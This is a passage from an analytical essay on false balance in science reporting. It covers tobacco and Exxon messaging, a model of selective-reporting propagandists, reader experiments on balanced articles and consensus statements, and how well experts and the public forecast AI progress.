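Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with the errors from assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than that assumption scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72% and the academic ones 69%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

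Exxon's public statements were very different from its internal projections. A graph in a confidential 1982 briefing for managers implied that the planet would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, said nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because the models "simply are not that good". Supran and colleagues found similar contrasts on other subjects.

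| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of climate models | Average skill score of 72% for the company's own models | In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, called the models "completely unproven" |
| When human-caused warming would stand out from natural changes | About 2000, give or take five years, in documents from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004 the company stated that uncertainties still limited its ability to determine the human role |
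| Chance of a new ice age | A 1977 briefing for top managers expected a period hotter than any in 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling |
| How much carbon people can burn and keep warming below 2°C | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 gave a range that includes modern estimates | Supran and colleagues knew of no warning to investors or customers |

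This comparison relies partly on hindsight. When Raymond wrote in 2000 that science could not yet support reasonable predictions, he could not check the company's forecasts against the temperatures of 2019. The forecasts that the scientists gave managers at the time are better evidence. They carried an uncertainty of about 21%, close to the 16% in academic work, and ruled out the possibility that people would cause no warming. Yet in 2000, five years after the IPCC had announced that it could detect a human effect, Raymond also wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

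The evidence of intent is thinner than in the tobacco case. A 1988 Exxon memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The wording is close to Panzer's, but one memo is much weaker evidence than 4,000 findings after a trial. Exxon also published some of its forecasts in scientific journals, so it contradicted its scientists in public more than it silenced them. ExxonMobil has disputed accounts like this one. Supran and Oreskes had given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, as the University of Miami's record of the paper states. Those interests have little bearing on the measurements, because the forecasts are public and anyone can compare them with the temperature record.

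### Which techniques need reporters

The two industries used several techniques, and only one of them depends on the balance norm.

A company can pay for sound research that draws attention away from its product. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues point out that his methods were sound. The companies valued his work because every other cause of lung cancer made it easier to question how much of the disease came from cigarettes. Drug companies have done something similar by choosing which methods to fund. Researchers who measured irregular heartbeats found that a class of heart drugs reduced them. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry had funded the first kind of study but not the second. These tactics can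 work without press coverage because doctors and regulators read the journals themselves.

A company can also select results, either by publicising the independent studies that happen to suit it or by running many studies and publishing only the favourable ones. This works even without the balance norm, because a company can reach its audience directly, as the committee did when it mailed its booklet to doctors. A reporter who wants a study for the other side will also find one ready to use.

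Demanding more proof costs less than either, because it requires no research. Panzer described research as the industry's way to resolve the health question, and the companies could always say that the research wasn't finished. Raymond made a similar demand when he wrote that the science was too uncertain to "justify drastic measures". This tactic sets the standard at certainty, although governments and doctors routinely act on strong but incomplete evidence. A company can make the demand in an advertisement or at a shareholders' meeting, and a reporter who prints it as the industry's response gives it a wider audience.

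Supplying experts to the press depends on the balance norm. A single dissenting scientist can be enough for a company, but he is of little use unless reporters feel obliged to quote both sides. Weatherall and colleagues note that the most effective propagandists Oreskes and Conway describe were prestigious scientists, often from other fields. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine legally required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. According to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry cited the rule to insist that broadcasters cover research favourable to the industry.

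Better reporting can therefore counter only part of the strategy. By 2006, leading American newspapers had almost stopped publishing articles that presented the cause of warming as a two-sided debate, but in 2013 Tillerson was still telling shareholders directly that climate models were "not competent".

### How honest studies can mislead

It is hard to prove from history alone that any of this worked. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the tobacco companies gave money to politicians, so governments might have acted slowly even without the committee. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist while leaving everything else unchanged.

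Scientists in the model compare two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse by a fixed amount. In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it a set number of times and shares the results with some colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The policy makers start out doubtful, run no experiments, and learn from a few of the scientists.

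The propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse. Even though the propagandist invents nothing and the scientists do nothing wrong, in many runs the scientists become more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues approximate the average result with a formula in which each round multiplies a policy maker's belief in the truth by two numbers, one above 1 from the scientists and one below 1 from the propagandist. If the product of these numbers is below 1, the policy makers become more wrong with each round.

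A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a treatment really works 60% of the time, and a reader is undecided between that figure and 50%. A laboratory that tries it on ten patients will see five or fewer successes about 37% of the time, just by chance. For a reader who treats it as an ordinary result, five successes in ten multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by

(0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵) / 0.5¹⁰ = 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82.

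One such result has little effect, but five multiply the odds by 0.96²⁵, or about 0.36, lowering a reader's confidence from 50% to about 26%.

A propagandist could easily find those five results. If 25 laboratories each treat ten patients, about five of them will report exactly five successes. All 25 together should see about 150 successes in 250 patients. A reader who knew that total would be more than 99% sure of the truth (odds of about 150 to 1). The reader who saw only the five results also saw real data, but didn't know that someone had chosen the studies.

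Larger studies mostly prevent this. A laboratory that treats 100 patients will see 50 or fewer successes only about 3% of the time, so 25 such laboratories would probably produce at most one misleading result. In the model, too, the propagandist does best when studies are small and the real difference is slight. Adding scientists can make matters worse if policy makers still listen to the same few, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to choose from. The method needs evidence that varies by chance, such as the results of medical trials. Nobody could use it against the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a correct proof checker gives the same answer every time.

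Weatherall and colleagues also tested a propagandist who runs studies and hides the unfavourable ones. This worked best when each study was as small as possible. With a treatment that works 55% of the time, a company could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, making the treatment seem never to work. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that it was better than the old treatment. But selecting other people's results was often more effective, especially in large fields with small studies. It is also cheaper and less risky, because nobody can dismiss the research as company-funded.

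### A fair journalist in the same model

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who has no wish to mislead anyone. The policy makers get all their information from this journalist. Each round, the journalist shares one randomly chosen result favouring each treatment, reusing an old result if no new one favours that treatment. Weatherall and colleagues compared this with a journalist who shares two results chosen at random from all the results, and with one who shares every result.

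On average, the fair journalist never left the policy makers better informed than the other two did, and often left them much worse informed. Because results that favour the better treatment tend to be more striking than those against it, the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but far more slowly.

If a journalist covering the 60% treatment pairs each study that found six or more successes in ten with one that found five or fewer, each pair multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 1.13 on average. Two studies chosen at random multiply them by about 1.5. An undecided reader would need about 24 balanced pairs to become 95% sure, but only seven or eight random ones. The journalist has reported real studies accurately but wasted most of the evidence, because readers never learn that favourable results are more common.

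### What the model leaves out

The policy makers in the model are unusually trusting. They treat each result from the propagandist as if it came from a laboratory, and they count it twice if a scientist has already told them about it. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. Someone who knew that the cigarette companies had put together the 1954 booklet could also have asked how many studies they had left out. But general suspicion can also do harm. Weatherall and colleagues mention earlier work in which apparently sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources split people into permanently opposed groups.

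Nobody in the model has a reason to prefer one answer. A smoker in 1954 wanted to hear that cigarettes were safe, and some legislators took the industry's money, so real people may have been easier to persuade than the policy makers in the simulation. The studies in the model are also equally sound and differ only by chance. In real disputes, some studies are badly designed, and leaving them out is good judgement, although to an outsider it can look just like a propagandist's selection.

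The model therefore can't show how much the tobacco campaign delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues accept this and rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for evidence that something similar happened. The model does show that the companies could have misled people without faking any results, so the absence of fraud is a poor defence.

It also has no equivalent of the Surgeon General's report. Policy makers receive one result at a time, and nobody gives them the combined total. Suppose the reader whose confidence in the truth fell to 26% after five selected studies then learned that all 25 laboratories together had seen 150 successes in 250 patients. Even if she mistakenly counted the five studies twice, her confidence would rise to about 98%.

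## How balanced reports change what readers believe

A reader who follows Bayes' rule can recover from five misleading studies once she learns the combined total, but real readers recover less completely. Researchers have given people balanced articles, with or without the total, and then asked what they believed. In most of these experiments, readers came away thinking that experts were more divided than they are. A single article usually has a small effect, and it often changes what readers think experts believe more than it changes their own views.

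### From quotations to beliefs

Most parents can't check for themselves whether vaccines cause autism, so they go by whether doctors seem to agree. If an article quotes one doctor who says vaccines are safe and another who says they aren't, parents may naturally assume that the profession is split.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested the effect of balanced reporting on 327 people. Each person read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only the claims against it, only the claims for it, or something unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the link between reading the balanced article and being less certain. This is consistent with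 balanced articles creating doubt by making experts seem divided, but it doesn't prove it, because Dixon and Clarke controlled only which article people read. Someone who became unsure about vaccines for another reason might then have assumed that experts were unsure too.

*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

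*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes two exceptions to this pattern. Corbett and Durfee (2004) found that adding a disagreeing expert's comments to a news story had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that reading pairs of conflicting articles increased people's uncertainty about one issue and reduced it about another.

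Quoting more people from the stronger side and choosing a dissenter with obviously poor credentials don't seem to work well as ways to correct a lopsided impression, though both should help if readers judge by the number and standing of the people in a story. Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp ran three experiments on climate change, in which contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the mainstream view appeared alongside them. The contrarian's expertise made no difference.

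*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested whether outnumbering the opponents of vaccination in a debate reduces their influence. The study showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television discussion about vaccinating against an invented disease, with either three supporters facing three opponents or five supporters facing one. The opponents did about as much damage to viewers' attitudes either way, even in an experiment where every guest spoke. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because at least 80% of the viewers who were asked to recall how many people were on each side did so correctly. The experiments measured attitudes to vaccination, not estimates of expert agreement, and viewers may not treat a television panel as a sample of the medical profession. Still, these experiments suggest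 that people respond more to the existence of a dispute than to who is on each side.

### When readers have the count

Koehler gave participants much better information than a news story gives its readers. In his first set of experiments, American participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review. Half the films had mostly good reviews, and the other half had divided the critics. Participants then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100. One group saw only the counts, while another also saw a sentence or two from the most positive review and the most negative one, labeled as such.

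Once people have the counts, two reviews chosen from opposite extremes add no information about how the critics divided, so people should have ignored the extracts. In all three versions of the experiment, however, those who saw them separated the acclaimed films from the divisive ones less sharply, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. At the smallest difference, about 61% of the people who saw extracts would do worse than the average person who saw only counts. The largest came from the version in which people had to rate each extract, and therefore read it, before estimating the film's score. This is worrying for news, where the quotations are usually more vivid than the statistics.

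Koehler then used a real panel of economists that the University of Chicago regularly polls. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Of the economists, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars. They were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

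The comments made economists seem less united on questions where they largely agreed, but made little difference on questions that divided them. False balance therefore did the most harm where readers had the most to learn from the experts. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough on those questions to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small, explaining about 3% of the variation not explained by other factors. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

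Koehler suggests several explanations, but his experiments can't distinguish between them. One is that people often forget how an example was selected. In a 1980 experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, although the researchers had told them that he was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make readers see the question as two-sided, and so pull their estimates towards an even split. Or the conflict itself may make people less confident about everything connected with it.

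Koehler didn't test whether numbers help, because every participant saw the counts and he had no comparison group that saw only the comments. The numbers clearly mattered a great deal, though. In the film experiment where the comments had the largest effect, the average estimate for the acclaimed films fell only from 89 to 84, while the divisive films stayed at about 54. Among the economics questions, the comments had the clearest effect when Koehler asked the vague question of how much the experts agreed. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, when he asked how many of 20 more economists would support the statement, which people could work out from the percentages.

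Some readers may also have had good reasons to hesitate about policy. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax argued that no sufficiently high tax was feasible worldwide. This is weak evidence of what most economists think, but it is a relevant objection to relying on a tax.

### Saying where the evidence lies

Dunwoody's weight-of-evidence reporting includes dissenters but adds a statement of what most experts think. Imundo and Rapp tested such a statement on climate change, and Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* reports that the statement led readers to give less weight to contrarians.

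Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured how much it helps to give people information before they read a falsely balanced article. They divided 714 Americans into five groups. One read nothing, and the other four read an article that gave mainstream and contrarian climate scientists equal standing. Before the article, one group read that studies had found 97% agreement among climate scientists, another read how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public, and a third read both texts. Everyone then estimated the level of scientific agreement and rated their own views from 1 to 5.

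| What people read | Estimated agreement among scientists | Acceptance of human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| 97% statement, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Tobacco explanation, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Both texts, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The balanced article lowered readers' estimate by about five points, a drop that was only just statistically significant. People who read nothing already gave an estimate 28 points below the true figure, so the article increased the existing error by about a fifth. The 97% statement raised the estimate far above its starting point despite the article. Explaining the tobacco strategy only offset the article's effect, and adding that explanation to the 97% statement did not raise the estimate further.

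A warning about false balance also helped in Schmid and colleagues' mock debates, whether or not a supporter of vaccination answered the opponent. The warning explained about 2% to 4% of the remaining variation in most of the attitudes they measured, while a good answer from a supporter explained 6% to 15% in the same two experiments. A broadcaster who invites a denier should therefore make sure another guest can reply, and shouldn't rely on a warning before the programme.

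How the consensus is stated also matters. Rode (2021) describes research in which simple text or a pie chart conveyed the climate consensus better than a comparison with doctors agreeing on a diagnosis. According to Koehler, other researchers found that merely describing an expert as one of the few who disagree didn't fully undo the effect of balance. Graham Dixon and colleagues had better results on vaccines when they put a photograph of one or more mainstream scientists beside the numbers. The best available approach seems to be a precise figure, with a face or a picture to match the dissenter's quotation.

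Weight-of-evidence reporting is weakest when someone disputes the count of experts. According to the Oregon Petition, more than 31,000 people with science degrees reject the idea that human emissions are disrupting the climate. The signatories make up about 0.3% of recent American science graduates, and more than 99% of them have no expertise in climate science. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which text from the petition cancelled the benefit of telling people about the consensus. In their own second experiment, with 392 people, the petition pushed supporters and opponents of free markets further apart on climate change. This didn't happen when people had first read about an old cigarette advertisement that claimed the backing of 20,679 physicians. A reporter facing a rival count may therefore have to explain who is in it.

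The method also requires a count of how many experts hold each view, or at least a sound judgement of what most of them think. Climate researchers have measured agreement in their field several times. On a new question, nobody may have asked the experts, and a reporter who guesses that "most" of them accept a claim could create a false impression of agreement. Old figures can create the same false impression when the evidence changes quickly.

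### Whether a stated consensus changes minds

Cook and colleagues' results also show why researchers disagree about the value of telling people what experts think. Compared with the balanced article alone, the 97% statement raised estimates of scientific agreement by almost 23 percentage points. Acceptance of human-caused warming rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and policy support by a fifth of a point. Across the groups that read the article, the statement had no statistically significant effect on acceptance or policy support.

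Supporters of consensus messages call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". They think people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept the finding, then to worry about it, and finally to support action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) examined this idea with 10,527 people. The message improved their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and their worry by about 0.05. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

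Even the improvement in estimates may not be entirely real, because people who have just read "97%" may repeat it from memory or to please the researcher. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* treats every answer at or near 97% as mere repetition and still finds that the message improved people's estimates. The people who answered 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the rest, which would be odd if they were only repeating the number.

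The legal scholar Dan Kahan questions whether laboratory results hold in everyday life, where people meet competing messages and interpret evidence to suit the groups they belong to. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win support for a climate policy by repeating the percentage of scientists who agree. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on a survey experiment with 2,545 people, adds that people also draw conclusions about the scientists from a consensus message. Someone who distrusts scientists may take their agreement as a sign of conformity.

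Balanced articles can change at least some readers' attitudes as well as their estimates. In an experiment by McCright and colleagues, balanced articles reduced both acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. The effect was strongest among conservatives, and liberals didn't change. Cook and colleagues, who cite that experiment, found no significant effect on people's own views in their own study.

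The dispute matters less for journalists than for campaigners. A reporter's job is to give readers an accurate picture of the evidence, and stating the consensus improves that picture. A reader who knows that 93% of economists prefer a carbon tax to fuel economy rules can still oppose the tax because she dislikes its effect on poor drivers. Her opposition would not mean that weight-of-evidence reporting had failed.

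### Experiments on AI news

No published study appears to have tested how false balance affects readers' beliefs about an AI capability claim. Experiments on AI news have mostly given people one-sided material and measured how it affects their fears and hopes.

*Big bang, low bar* describes critics, including the editors of Nature, who think that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in the largest study discussed here, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which included three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York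 Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower their concern about present harms. In May 2024, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significant after correcting for the number of tests. In June, with a larger sample, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read.

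This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs. But the critics could still be right about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. An experiment on readers can't show whether editors drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction.

These results are also weak evidence of what people think AI can do. The "capability" question was how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so it mixed ability with likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi noticed a similar difficulty after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

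Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after several pages of reading. One question was whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Most people read about language models or recommendation systems, in text that either used human terms, such as models that "think", or avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to almost all of the answers.

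Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe, though the second change is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after. A combined measure covered whether AI would match or replace human workers and whether people would want it to. On that measure, the data were seven times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one. These readers came to see AI as more dangerous without clearly changing their views of how capable it is, so research on frightening coverage can't replace research on capability claims.

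Other one-sided messages have had uneven effects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidising its use. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey in which 2,440 Americans read forecasts that AI would transform the economy at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their views on retraining or a basic income.

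*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research by making people think that scientists agreed. Readers therefore seem to use expert agreement as a guide to AI, as they do with vaccines and the climate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk followed by a two-sided conversation. If AI development went ahead unimpeded, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Hearing two sides therefore doesn't always move people towards the middle. But the audience had chosen to attend and had also heard the talk, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the conversation.

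Researchers could easily test this directly by writing three versions of a story about the Riemann proof. The first would describe the computer checks, the second would add a commentator who thinks language models can't prove anything, and the third would include both and state that independent checkers had accepted the proof. Readers would then estimate how likely the proof was to be valid and what share of mathematicians accepted it. The researchers should repeat the test with AI claims that turned out to be false, because otherwise a story that made people believe every announcement would look like the best one.

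The climate results may not show how large the effect is on less familiar subjects. Most participants already had an opinion about global warming, but few people have one about the zeros of the zeta function, so a single article about the zeros might influence them more. Koehler thought that unfamiliarity could either weaken or strengthen the effect. Readers might pay more attention to credentials and discount a lone dissenter, or they might take any sign of conflict as proof that the experts don't know.

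## What AI experts forecast, what the public expects and what happened

To avoid false balance, reporters need to know how much experts agree. Climate reporters could look this up because researchers had measured it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that collects checkable forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, and the public mostly expects slower progress than the experts do. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on most of the abilities measured since.

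### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, whose participants were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies.

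Each survey has five or six questions, most with rules for deciding the answer later. The question about self-driving taxis, for example, specifies how automated a car must be and which companies' financial reports will count. When the answer is a number, as it is here, panelists give a figure they think the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range around it. The institute pays panelists to take part and adds prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they really expect.

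The panel is an imperfect sample. Only 8% of the experts who answered the first survey worked at a top AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. And 28%, twice the expected share, had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. But several panelists skipped questions because they had inside information, so the people who knew most about unreleased models may have been the least likely to answer, and reweighting can't correct for that. Most of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so they may think harder about such questions than the average American.

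### How far experts disagree

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. They were just as divided about what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. A quarter said at least half, and another quarter said a tenth or less.

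In their written reasons, many who thought AI likely to solve a Millennium problem cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one. A doubter cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to the problems. The executive was closer to the truth, even though he had a commercial interest and the mathematician apparently had none. A rival company, OpenAI, solved the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after the executive spoke.

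Individual experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' ranges into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates.

Across the LEAP questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the spread in forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty, reflected in the width of their ranges, and 51% came from disagreement between experts. A reporter who quotes one confident expert on each side conveys the disagreement but leaves out the uncertainty.

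Where experts work hardly helps predict what they forecast. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in 32, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The small group sizes could have hidden modest differences, but the results don't support the common view that company employees are excited about AI while economists are skeptical.

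### The gap with the public

Experts and the public differed more clearly. Murphy and colleagues compared them on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number plainly meant more AI progress. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 9% of these, while the public expected less progress in 71% and more in 21%. The public therefore expected less progress in about 77% of the forecasts where the groups differed. The public opinion chapter of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's yearly review, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), misstates this. It says the public expected slower progress in 71% of forecasts "when they diverge", but 71% is the share of all 68.

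| Forecast | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |

The count of 68 makes the gap look more uniform than it is. It comes from only 14 questions, most of which asked about several dates or percentiles, and with so many participants even a small difference can be statistically significant. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Ignoring ties, this would happen about 58% of the time, which means many Americans expected more from AI than many experts did.

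On some questions the pattern reversed, and the public's forecasts were higher than the experts'. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, while the experts expected 1.6%. According to Stanford HAI, the public also expected AI to use more electricity and thought it more likely to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. After the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 and the Riemann proof in November, the public's forecast on the prize problems looks better than the experts'. That may have been luck, since members of the public who had been less accurate in earlier studies tended to expect faster progress on this question, though the correlation was weak.

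### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect an average score of

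*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot control the second term on the right. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating their honest belief.

The score also differs between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. The forecaster who says "30%" every morning, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, averages 0.21. Suppose a colleague says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. She is just as well calibrated but averages a better score, about 0.085, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

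LEAP will count a Millennium problem as solved by AI once the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and probably essential. If the answer is yes, the median expert's forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 scores 0.64, where lower is better. The quarter of experts who said 10% or less score at least 0.81, and the quarter who said 50% or more score at most 0.25. The public's median was higher than the experts', so it scores better. A forecast of 30%, for instance, would score 0.49. But one score isn't enough to tell which group understands AI better.

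An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has more settled questions. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results, from which the Brier scores can be calculated.

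| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Result on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Result on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Result on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |

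The experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so both would have done much better by saying 50% each time. But these four questions were related and all had surprising outcomes, so they aren't a fair sample of either group's judgement. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread much faster than they did.

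The tournament also gives little reason to trust the public over the specialists. Educated members of the public did far worse than the median participant, scoring at about the 3rd percentile. But individual experts and superforecasters did not outperform a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### FrontierMath and other results

The Brier score is for probabilities of events, so it doesn't suit the FrontierMath forecasts, which predict the percentage of problems AI will solve. LEAP instead gives each median forecast a penalty equal to half its distance from the result. It scores the lower and upper ends of each panelist's range by a similar rule.

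Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath from hundreds of unpublished problems. Tier 1 problems are near the level of a strong undergraduate or a mathematics olympiad, while Tier 3 problems need a specialist in the relevant area. Epoch later added Tier 4, whose problems would take an expert weeks or months. LEAP's question covers only Tiers 1 to 3. Models were solving less than 10% of Tier 4 when the panel answered in 2025, so anyone who confused the two sets would have thought the forecasts far too optimistic.

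The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 was 19% when LEAP first asked. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd doesn't state the tier, but he is a LEAP panelist comparing the results with his own forecasts on that question. The best score can't fall, so the experts' median of 75% for 2030 is already at least 19 points too low and the public's 50% is at least 44 points too low. Under LEAP's rule, the penalties for these errors are at least 9.5 and 22 points. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, a level AI reached over four years early.

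Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In a LEAP survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

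A comment below the institute's post gives some reason for caution. The set behind that 33% had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous four leading models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. By that count, the new model raised the number of solved problems from three to five. This was real progress, but each problem in such a small set is worth almost seven percentage points.

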